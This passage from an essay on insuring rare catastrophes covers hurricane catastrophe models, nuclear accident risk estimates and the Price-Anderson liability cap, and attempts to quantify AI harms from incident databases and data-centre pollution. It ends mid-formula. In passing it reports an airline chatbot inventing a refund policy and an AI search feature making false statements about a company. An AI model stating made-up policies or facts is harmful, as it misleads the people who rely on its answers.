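Sources differ on how many insurers failed. Lecomte and Gahagan list nine that Andrew bankrupted directly, and a tenth that could not afford its contribution to the fund that paid the failed companies' claims. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, give 11. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) also cites an industry count of at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993.

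Eight of the nine failed insurers that Lecomte and Gahagan count were Florida companies with between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of capital each. The nine left more than $400 million in unpaid claims, and the guarantee fund could raise only about $70 million under its normal limit. Florida's legislature let the fund borrow the rest and let insurers add 2% a year to policyholders' bills to repay the debt. Homeowners across the state therefore paid for part of a risk that the failed companies had underpriced.

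Within hours of landfall, AIR told its clients that insured losses could reach about $13 billion, while early guesses elsewhere in the industry were around $5 billion. Clark later recalled that an underwriter at Lloyd's of London replied, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" AIR's estimate turned out to be about 16% below the actual insured losses.

That estimate tested only part of AIR's model, because the storm's landfall and strength were already known. Pricing depends on which storms a modeller considers possible beforehand. According to Churney and Ma, AIR's catalogue in 1992 already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion. They had an interest in saying so, but Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued months after the storm that Andrew had not been a rare event. She thought a severe hurricane over Long Island and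 New England could cost well over $20 billion.

### The parts of a catastrophe model

A *catastrophe model* simulates thousands of possible disasters and gives a loss and a frequency for each. Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future* lists the five parts of a current model at Moody's, which owns the modelling firm RMS. Clark's 1986 paper shows how each part can work for hurricanes.

1. The event set is a list of possible storms with their frequencies. Clark started from the 113 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1985, about 1.3 a year. She fitted probability distributions to the number of storms per year, the place of landfall, and each storm's central pressure, size, speed and direction. The computer then drew new storms from these distributions. Clark smoothed the landfall rates along the coast, so that a stretch with no recorded hurricane still had some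 chance of one.
2. The hazard part calculates how severe the storm is at each place. The square of the wind speed rises in proportion to the difference in air pressure between the storm's edge and its centre. The wind then weakens with distance from the band of strongest winds and with time since landfall. Clark calculated a wind speed for every postal code in the storm's path.
3. The vulnerability part is a damage function for a single building. It converts wind speed into the share of the building's value lost, depending on how and when the owner built it. Engineers derive it from tests of materials and from past claims.
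4. The exposure part is a list of the insured buildings, with their locations, values and types of construction.
5. The financial part applies the terms of the contracts, such as deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance.

Clark simulated 2,000 years of hurricanes for an imaginary company insuring $7.2 billion of property. The company's losses averaged $9.0 million a year. They exceeded $10 million in only one year in five, and $117.9 million in one year in a hundred.

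Even thousands of random draws may contain very few rare storms, such as a Category 5 hurricane in Maine. Walters and Morin (1997), in *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited*, therefore recommend drawing more of these storms than chance would produce and giving each one a correspondingly lower probability. Their library has more than 5,000 storms.

### Five storms and a premium

A library of five invented storms is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an insurer's model gives these losses for its present policies.

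| Storm | Frequency per year | Loss | Frequency × loss | Chance per year of a storm at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hurricane | 0.2 | $15 million | $3.0 million | 24% |
| Moderate hurricane | 0.06 | $50 million | $3.0 million | 7.4% |
| Strong hurricane that just misses the main city | 0.01 | $150 million | $1.5 million | 1.7% |
| Strong hurricane that hits the city | 0.005 | $300 million | $1.5 million | 0.7% |
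| Extreme hurricane that hits the city | 0.002 | $500 million | $1.0 million | 0.2% |

The *average annual loss* is insurers' name for the expected loss per year. It is the sum of the fourth column, $10 million.

The right-hand column assumes that storms strike independently of one another. The chance that a year contains at least one storm costing x or more is then

1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the combined frequency of all storms that cost at least x. For $150 million, λ is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.017, which gives 1.7%.

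The 1-in-100-year loss is the smallest amount that the year's costliest storm has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Here it is $150 million, and the chance of a costlier storm is 0.7% a year. Insurers call this a *probable maximum loss* and use it to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy. The name is misleading, because over thirty years this insurer has a 40% chance of at least one storm that costs $150 million or more, and a 19% chance of at least one that costs more than $150 million.

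In the other 60% of thirty-year periods, none of the three costliest storms occurs, and an average of past claims would be two fifths too low. The event table also accounts for new construction. If the insured property doubles in value, every loss in the table and the average annual loss also double, while an average of past claims would take decades to catch up.

The premium also needs a risk load. Walters and Morin set the profit margin in proportion to the standard deviation of yearly losses. In their example, ordinary household claims vary by about 8% of their mean from year to year and earn a margin of 3%. The standard deviation for the five storms is the square root of the sum of frequency × loss², which is $37 million, or 370% of the mean. The margin is therefore 3% × 370/8, or 139% of the expected loss. Walters and Morin's own hurricane example, with a variation of 350%, gives 131%.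 Their commissions, taxes and other expenses, less investment income, take 15% of the premium, so the premium is

($10 million + $13.9 million) / 0.85 = $28.1 million

or almost three times the expected loss.

The insurer could buy reinsurance that covers $250 million of losses above the first $50 million. Its own loss would then be $50 million in each of the three middle storms and $250 million in the extreme one, and the standard deviation would fall by half. The reinsurer also charges a risk load, though. In Walters and Morin's example, reinsurance cuts the insurer's margin from 131% to 65% but raises the homeowner's price by 8%.

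### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005. Just after landfall, the three main modelling firms put insured losses at $9 billion to $26 billion, Canadian Underwriter reported. On September 10 RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion. In October a preliminary count by ISO (2005) came to $34.4 billion, about a third above the top of the first range. By December the consultants Towers Perrin (2005) expected $39.9 billion to $54.6 billion.

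The models simulated strong hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico but not the failure of New Orleans's levees. In Carrier Management (2015), Clark wrote that the storm surge models of the time were inadequate and did not address a breach. Some models left out surge altogether, according to Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005). AIR's model included surge but not inland flooding, because most insurers do not cover it. After Katrina, it was unclear whether the courts would make insurers pay for some of the flooding anyway.

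Insurers had also entered some property locations incorrectly and understated property values. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik 2025) quotes Clark calling the replacement cost estimates for commercial buildings "woefully inadequate".

Clark also blamed insurers for relying too heavily on probable maximum losses. If a company insures homes in several states, Florida hurricanes may determine its 1-in-100-year loss. The company can then insure much more property in Louisiana without changing that figure, which doesn't reflect how much one storm there could cost.

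Even so, Churney and Ma report that only three Florida insurers, all very small, failed after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons. None failed because of Katrina, although it cost more than twice as much as Andrew. Churney and Ma credit the wide use of models. Reinsurance also helped. Towers Perrin expected reinsurers and capital markets to bear about half of Katrina's losses.

Modellers later added storm surge, but in 2024 Hurricane Helene caused severe flooding far inland, around Asheville in North Carolina. The insurance broker Jencap, whose report Naik quotes, complained that traditional models had concentrated on the coast and underestimated inland flooding. Simulating ten thousand hurricanes does not correct for a kind of damage that the model leaves out. Clark told ProgramBusiness that the uncertainty around the estimates was "pretty much just as wide" as before Katrina.

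### Rival models and the choice between them

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures coastal property, runs four commercial models on the same $152 billion of property. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives these results for hurricanes and thunderstorms, excluding storm surge, which TWIA does not cover.

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
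|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk (formerly AIR) | $491 million | $8.5 billion | $22.4 billion |
| RMS | $413 million | $6.8 billion | $21.0 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $345 million | $5.8 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Cotality | $325 million | $5.9 billion | $14.6 billion |

In each column the highest figure is about one and a half times the lowest. That is a wide gap for a company setting prices, but a small one next to the twentyfold difference in carbon prices that Ye and colleagues found when they compared climate damage functions. Similar estimates can still be wrong. In 2005 three firms produced similar ranges for Katrina, and all were too low.

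Models can also change a great deal between versions. Verisk's estimate of TWIA's average annual loss rose by 19% in a year, while the insured property grew by only 12%. Cotality's estimate fell by 1%.

An insurer that moved from Verisk to Cotality would cut its estimated average loss by a third for the same buildings, so it could charge less and hold less capital. One unnamed modeller told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is a single remark, but the incentive is easy to see. A similar incentive discourages accurate property data, because, as Clark told Naik, higher values mean higher losses and probably higher premiums.

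Insurers competing for customers benefit from low loss estimates, but a high estimate helps them when they ask a regulator for a rate increase. JLC's *Insurance Industry Relies on Flawed Models to Set Rates* summarizes an investigation by the Herald-Tribune, a Florida newspaper, which found that several insurers had asked regulators for higher rates after using models that left out details, such as roof shape, that would have lowered the estimated losses.

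Florida averages several models to reduce the effect of any single one. After Hurricane Andrew, the state set up the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reinsures home insurers. Its premiums depend on six models that a state commission has approved. According to the fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), its actuaries rank the models by expected loss and weight them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so an unusually low or high estimate has little influence.

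### What the method depends on

Simulation works for hurricanes because modellers can estimate how often storms occur separately from how much they cost. Loss records from the 1920s are almost useless because the buildings have changed, but weather records from that time are still useful because hurricanes obey the same physics today. Clark could therefore combine 86 years of weather data with data on the current year's property. A model of AI accidents would need a long record of comparable events and a reason to think that old events are still a guide to new ones.

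Hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and Walters and Morin warned that the past hundred years may not represent the next hundred. The modellers used by the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) therefore supply two sets of hurricane frequencies, one for the long-term average and one for current conditions. In RMS's model, switching from the first to the second raises the average annual loss from $374 million to $413 million.

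The method also needs data from many smaller events of the same kind as the large ones. Weak hurricanes damage roofs every few years, and the claims show how much damage a given wind does to a given type of house. But TWIA's report warns that modellers calibrate on very sparse loss data. Levee failure in New Orleans was even harder to model, because nobody could learn from minor storms what would happen once the levees broke.

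Hurricane modellers must also know what is at risk. They can locate a building, estimate the cost of replacing it, and check the policy to see what the insurer would owe. A model of AI failures would need similar data on which firms depend on each AI system and which losses their insurers have agreed to cover.

Nobody can check a 1-in-1,000-year loss against experience. Clark acknowledged in 1986 that there were no actual data to compare with her distribution of losses. She proposed instead testing her assumptions separately, by comparing simulated storms with historical ones and estimated damage with real claims.

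## Nuclear accidents: engineering estimates and the liability cap

Unlike Clark, who had 86 years of storms to work from, nuclear engineers in the 1950s had no accidents at commercial power plants to study. Congress wanted to know what one might cost before deciding who should pay. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor that lost its cooling water while its emergency cooling and containment building also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven estimated that this could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Multiplying the property damage by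 this chance gives an expected property loss of $7,000 per reactor-year.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers later found a way to build such a probability from the probabilities of smaller failures, such as broken pumps, because they had records of those but not of meltdowns. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. A *fault tree* gives the probability that a safety system fails by working backwards from the failure through the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

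An invented chain shows the arithmetic:

1. A cooling pipe bursts, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year.
2. Emergency cooling fails. It has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000.
3. The containment building leaks, with a chance of 1 in 10.

The reactor core melts if the first two steps happen, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 million a year. Radioactive material escapes if all three happen, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 million.

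Now suppose that both pumps draw on one power supply, which fails 1 time in 200. The pumps are as reliable as before, but the chance of a melted core rises to about 1 in 196,000. A tree that leaves out the shared power supply gives a precise answer that understates this chance by a factor of about 50. Engineers call this problem a *common-cause failure*, and insurers call it accumulation.

### The Reactor Safety Study

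The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear regulation in 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. The study applied these methods to American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed 60 people over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They studied the two types of water-cooled reactor in commercial use, which had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

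Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Most meltdowns would cause no early deaths. The worst accident they listed, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of property damage.

In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, the economist William Wood valued an early death at $300,000 and a later death from cancer at $150,000. Adding up losses along his curve gives an expected loss of roughly $12,000 per reactor-year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, had made rough corrections to the probabilities and the health effects. The same calculation with its figures gives about $600,000 per reactor-year.

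### The 1978 review

The NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that its confidence range was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had too little data on many components, used some wrong statistical methods and mishandled common-cause failures. But the team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. They doubted that fires, earthquakes and operators' mistakes added as little risk as the study concluded. They also noted that nobody can prove that a set of trees includes every way an accident could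 happen.

Even so, they called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study against the charge of optimism. It concluded that the study's estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also that the range was 13 times too narrow.

The NRC then disowned the study's executive summary, which had stated that other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear accidents to kill large numbers of people. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes a passage in which the NRC also said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

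### What has happened since

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had already named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. According to an NRC history, the accident saved the Rasmussen team's study from irrelevance.

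A reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. The observed frequency of accidents depends on which reactors and events one counts. The table's 1981 figures come from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which counted accidents that ended a reactor's life. The later rows use round totals of about 5,000 reactor-years for the United States and 20,000 for the world.

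| Events counted | Reactor-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, among US water-cooled reactors to early 1981 | 517 | 1 in 517 |
| The same plus Fermi 1 in Michigan, among all US power reactors to early 1981 | 539 | 1 in 270 |
| Three Mile Island, among US reactors to date | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as three accidents | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
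| The same accidents, as five destroyed reactors | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five reactors plus smaller melts at Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent in France (two) | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

In 1981 the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years looked badly wrong, because it implied only a 2.5% chance of a melt in 517 reactor-years. Over the 5,000 American reactor-years to date, it implies a 22% chance of at least one, so having had one is unremarkable. Worldwide, it implies one expected accident and an 8% chance of three or more.

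If the five reactors count separately, the chance of that many accidents falls to 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima, so they are poor evidence of three independent accidents. A critic could also exclude Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team never studied its Soviet design. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were one of the two types in the study, and an earthquake set off the accident, a cause that Lewis and colleagues thought the study had dismissed too easily.

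On this evidence, Rasmussen's central estimate of how often reactor cores melt was probably a few times too low, and the observed rate lies near the pessimistic end of the range. That is a respectable result for an estimate made without accident data. But the evidence doesn't test the estimates for one-in-a-billion accidents, which determine how heavy the tail is.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before it had a reliable estimate of the risk. Private insurers would then offer no more than $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and utilities did not want to build without more. The act added a government promise of $500 million and limited the industry's total liability to the sum of the two. Congress meant the law to last ten years. It has extended it five times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, according to the free-market blog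 MasterResource.

The current layers, from figures that the American Nuclear Society gives, are:

- **Private insurance.** The owner of each large reactor has had to buy $500 million of liability insurance since January 2024.
- **The industry pool.** If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors share the next $15.6 billion or so, roughly $165 million for each reactor. They pay in yearly instalments after the accident.
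- **The public promise.** Above a total of about $16.1 billion, the industry owes nothing more. The law commits Congress to consider further compensation but names no sum.

The pool therefore holds almost no money before an accident. At a U.S. Senate hearing on renewing the law (*Senate Hearing 107-666*), a speaker asked how to make sure that companies could pay after one. An accident large enough to use up the whole pool might also close many of the reactors whose owners owed the money.

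The limit on liability is a subsidy, although it appears in no budget. Some defenders of the law denied this, because no accident had ever cost more than the limit. In the magazine Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes answered with car insurance: if the government paid his premium, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. A reactor's owner gets the same help every year by not having to insure against damage above the limit. The value of that help, before any risk load, is the expected loss above the limit K:

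subsidy per reactor-year = ∫ P(D > x) dx, for x from K upward

where D is the damage that a reactor causes in a year.

The limit may also weaken an owner's incentive to spend on safety. Heyes accepted that any serious accident would cost the owner a great deal, including the reactor itself, but far less than the $100 billion of damage he thought a worst case could cause.

### Valuing the subsidy with two numbers

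Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to calculate the expected loss above the limit from what insurers charged below it. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic distribution, in which

P(D > x) = 1 / (1 + (x/s)^β)

Here s sets the scale and β sets how quickly the tail thins. For large losses the curve behaves like a Pareto distribution with index β. They fitted it to the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and to the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. The subsidy came to $60 million per reactor-year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the liability limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

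Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the same method but found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. Correcting the mistake cut the estimates by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce the $22 million to between $2 million and $6 million.

Other estimates differ even more. The anti-nuclear group NIRS reports a 1975 estimate from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor in 2001 dollars. It also reports a federal Energy Information Administration estimate of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry, or about $28 million per reactor.

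A simple calculation shows why the method is fragile. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-500 chance each year of doing at least $25 million of damage outside the plant, about the cost of the Three Mile Island claims. Suppose larger losses follow a Pareto distribution up to a maximum of $1 trillion.

| Tail index | Expected loss within the first $160 million | Expected loss above $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
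| 2 | $92,000 | $180 |
| 1.5 | $110,000 | $5,500 |
| 1.2 | $128,000 | $51,000 |
| 1 | $143,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.7 | $174,000 | $3.1 million |
| 0.6 | $188,000 | $7.5 million |

The expected loss within the insured layer only doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while the expected loss above the limit rises about 40,000-fold. Even if an insurer knew the risk of small accidents perfectly, one could infer very little about the subsidy from its premiums. The slope of Dubin and Rothwell's curve therefore depended heavily on the worst-case probability, which could not be checked against any accident record.

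Their result can at least be compared with experience. If a worst-case accident did $100 billion of damage above the limit, an annual subsidy of $22 million per reactor would imply one such accident in about 4,500 reactor-years. Reactors worldwide have melted down only slightly more often than that, and most of those meltdowns did far less damage. A subsidy a tenth as large would imply one in 45,000, which is easier to believe.

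Heyes had little faith in either number. He wrote in Regulation that the method assumes someone inside an insurance company knows the true probabilities, whereas insurers and economists share a "symmetric ignorance". He thought the true subsidy might be ten times his own estimate and did not consider his figure closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's. (His article also puts the subsidy at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a large reactor sells nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $3 million comes to about 0.04 cents.) An expert witness in a Canadian court case over a similar limit still cited the $22 million figure.

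### Did the insurers know better?

People who want to insure AI see nuclear insurance as an encouraging example. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that nuclear insurers successfully priced a rare catastrophe with very little loss data. Trout and colleagues also cite nuclear power as a precedent and want government backstops for the worst AI losses.

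Trout's main evidence is the work of Chernick and colleagues, who inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. Rasmussen estimated once in 20,000, and Trout cites a 1992 NRC study as showing that the insurers were closer.

The inference works backwards from the price. In 1981 an owner paid between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover against damage to the plant. Chernick and colleagues assumed that expenses took 30% of the premium and that three quarters of expected claims came from accidents that used up the whole $300 million. The upper premium then implies a yearly chance of

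($1.75 million × 0.70 × 0.75) / $300 million = 1 in 327

and the lower one implies 1 in 571. After adjustments for interest and refunds, and a similar calculation for liability cover, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

These prices date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, so they are not evidence that insurers foresaw the accident. The assumption about three quarters of claims also came from a record dominated by that accident.

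Better evidence comes from before the accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island that insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of liability cover, with the price per million falling in steps to $1,000 for the layers above $40 million. With 58% of the premium available for claims, the $1,000 price implies a 1 in 1,700 chance per reactor-year of a loss that large. Wood applied the same method to the layer that contains a $25 million loss and got about 1 in 1,060. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers were wrong by a factor of two. Rasmussen's curve gave 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly.

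This supports the insurers, although it rests on one accident. Wood thought it rash for the government to keep overriding their judgment. But the head of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The 1 in 1,700 may therefore reflect a minimum price for capital, like the floor in Kreps's formula, rather than a belief about the likelihood of accidents. Chernick and colleagues thought the risk load was small, because a total loss would have cost the American insurers in the pool only about 4% of a year's profits. If the load was larger than they thought, the insurers' true estimate was lower than 1 in 400.

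The later record also supports the insurers' estimate less than Trout suggests. By 1992 American reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years with one melted core, which was closer to the insurers' 1 in 400 than to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. After 5,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about 12 serious accidents, but there has still been only one, so Rasmussen's figure is now closer. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have been right about the reactors of 1981, although there is no way to check.

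The comparison covers only accidents within the policy limits. The insurers paid up to the $300 million limit for damage to the plant at Three Mile Island, while claims from the public cost about $25 million. Their liability policies stopped at $160 million, so the premiums contain no estimate of an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima. Wood considered that the insurers might have refused to sell more cover because they thought larger accidents likely, or because they thought them very unlikely but could not spread the risk. The refusal is consistent with either explanation.

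Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect insurers from the worst losses, and that the maximum cover insurers offer has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. They now provide $500 million, about 3% of the $16.1 billion the industry could owe after an accident, and they have never priced damage above that.

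## Adding up measured AI harms: incident records, data-centre pollution and AI taxes

Nuclear engineers had records of broken pumps long before they had a melted core. For AI, the nearest equivalents are measurements of data centres' electricity use and lists of incidents compiled from news reports, company disclosures and lawsuits. Economists can price the electricity with methods already used for power stations. The incidents are much harder to price because the lists mix real harms with near misses and warnings.

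### Pricing the pollution from data centres

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that generating electricity for US data centres did about $25 billion of damage in 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Electricity.** Muller started from a commercial database of about 2,800 working data centres. For each one, he multiplied the power its computers can draw by an allowance for cooling and other overheads, by the 8,760 hours in a year, and by 55%, the share of capacity he assumed was in use. A centre with 20 megawatts of computers and 30% overhead would use about 125,000 megawatt-hours a year. All of them together used 251 million, between 5% and 6% of US generation.
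2. **Emissions.** He multiplied each centre's electricity by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in its region of the grid, counting wind, solar and nuclear plants as well as coal and gas.
3. **Deaths.** A pollution model called AP4 converts the emissions into fine particles in the air of each county, and the particles into early deaths. Muller valued each death at $10 million, a standard American figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.
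4. **Climate damage.** He priced each tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, the social cost of carbon that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023.

Climate damage came to $20.0 billion and air pollution to $4.6 billion. Dividing these amounts by their unit prices gives about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 460 early deaths a year.

Muller's total ranges from $10 billion to $33 billion. The low figure comes from a carbon price of $50 a tonne, and the high one from assuming that data centres run at 75% of capacity. A wider set of carbon prices would widen the range. Ye and colleagues got prices of $29 and $599 a tonne from two rival climate damage functions, which would put the total at roughly $8 billion and $68 billion. The dispute over extreme climate losses therefore affects the estimate of AI's pollution damage, because four fifths of that estimate is carbon emissions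 valued at a carbon price.

Muller attributed about 15% of data centres' damage, or $3.7 billion, to AI, based on a published estimate of AI's share of their energy use. He called this provisional, since nobody knows the true share. If AI raised US output by 0.5%, AI's share of the damage would equal 2.4% of the gain.

The $3.7 billion covers only harm from the power stations that supply AI, not harm from what AI systems do. A data centre used to design vaccines would add as much to the figure as one used to break into banks, if both drew the same electricity from the same grid. The omitted harm could easily be larger than the estimate. A $1 trillion disaster with a 1 in 270 chance of happening each year would add another $3.7 billion to the expected yearly loss, and measurements of electricity use cannot show whether the real chance is higher or lower.

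### Counting incidents

Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, who compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. The number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the number of cases by 3.7 and the higher rate by 11.

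Eling warned against reading these rates as actuarial loss estimates. A count can rise because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, journalists took more interest, or a database widened its coverage. The rates also leave out how much each incident cost, so even a perfect count would not be enough to calculate an expected loss.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Some of its entries involve no loss. One entry, the OECD's *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (2026), reports that experts in China and Europe had warned of algorithmic errors and herd behaviour in financial markets. The warning belongs in a list of hazards, but multiplying the number of entries by an average loss would wrongly assign it a loss.

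In the OECD's data, 95.5% of incidents raise a question of accountability, but this figure covers only the cases people chose to report and is weak evidence about AI use in general. Physical harm is more than twice as common in incidents where no human supervised the system as in incidents with full supervision. Supervision may prevent injuries, but the unsupervised systems may also be of a different kind. For example, more of them may be vehicles.

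Companies have good reason to hide their failures, and nobody knows how many they hide. Better reporting could improve the records. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the system American aviation workers use to report safety problems. Trout and colleagues propose something similar and would also require companies to disclose severe incidents.

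### Incidents per unit of use

The number of AI incidents can rise even as the technology gets safer, if use grows faster than incidents do. Road safety researchers account for this by dividing deaths by miles driven, and Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent for AI. They made an index of incidents and an index of use, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared them in 2025.

The incident index is the simple average of four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and press coverage; moderation figures and child-abuse reports from OpenAI; account bans and child-abuse reports from Anthropic; and lawsuits about generative AI. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to AI models, with spending given double weight.

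By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% since 2023. The fall does not depend on any one series, because removing any of them still leaves the ratio at 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. However, narrower comparisons give very different estimates of the size of the fall.

| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Final ratio, as a share of the starting one |
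|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four series | All five series | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 20% |
| AI Incident Database | Company spending on AI models | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Company spending on AI models | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Messages to ChatGPT (2024 to 2025 only) | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 88% |

Only the bottom row compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows hardly any improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that OpenAI got better at catching violations, which would hide a real fall in the rate. That is plausible, but then the large falls in the other rows could also come from changes in reporting. Newspapers lose interest in ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and Trout and colleagues think that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

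The measures of use are also flawed. The volume of text that models process can rise steeply without people making more requests, because newer models generate long passages of hidden reasoning before they answer. Google adds to this volume by running AI on ordinary searches. Spending, by contrast, understates growth in use because the price of a given level of performance has fallen. Because there are only three yearly data points, and some series lack figures for 2023, Trout and colleagues claim only that use has grown substantially faster than incidents.

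Even if the 80% fall in the incident rate is real, AI may not have become cheaper to insure. Expected loss per unit of use would still have risen if the average cost of an incident had risen more than fivefold. Total expected loss, which matters to a government, would be 3.8 times as high as in 2023 even if the average cost had not changed.

### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which the company blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos models,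 which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of losses even if the risk itself stays the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2, 3.8 times as many incidents will typically produce a largest loss about three times as big. With an index of 0.7, it will be nearly seven times as big. The jump from a refund to contracts worth tens of millions is far larger than either, but it compares only a few hand-picked examples. A proper test would need the cost of every large incident, which the databases were not built to record.

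The closest evidence measured in money comes from cyber losses, for which Chen and Wang list tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, low enough to make the mean loss infinite. AI failures, like cyber attacks, can cause many losses at once. But Eling argues that AI risk is not simply another form of cyber risk, because an AI system can do harm through a bad prediction or a biased decision without being attacked. A tail index taken from cyber insurance is therefore a guess when applied to AI losses.

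#### Systems near a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theoretical reason to expect extreme outcomes. Suppose a single number determines whether an AI system stays in a safe state. The number might be the computing power behind the system or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Below a threshold the loss is zero. Above it, the system moves into a harmful state, and the loss depends on how far the number has passed the threshold. Call that distance z, and suppose the loss is

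L = k z^b

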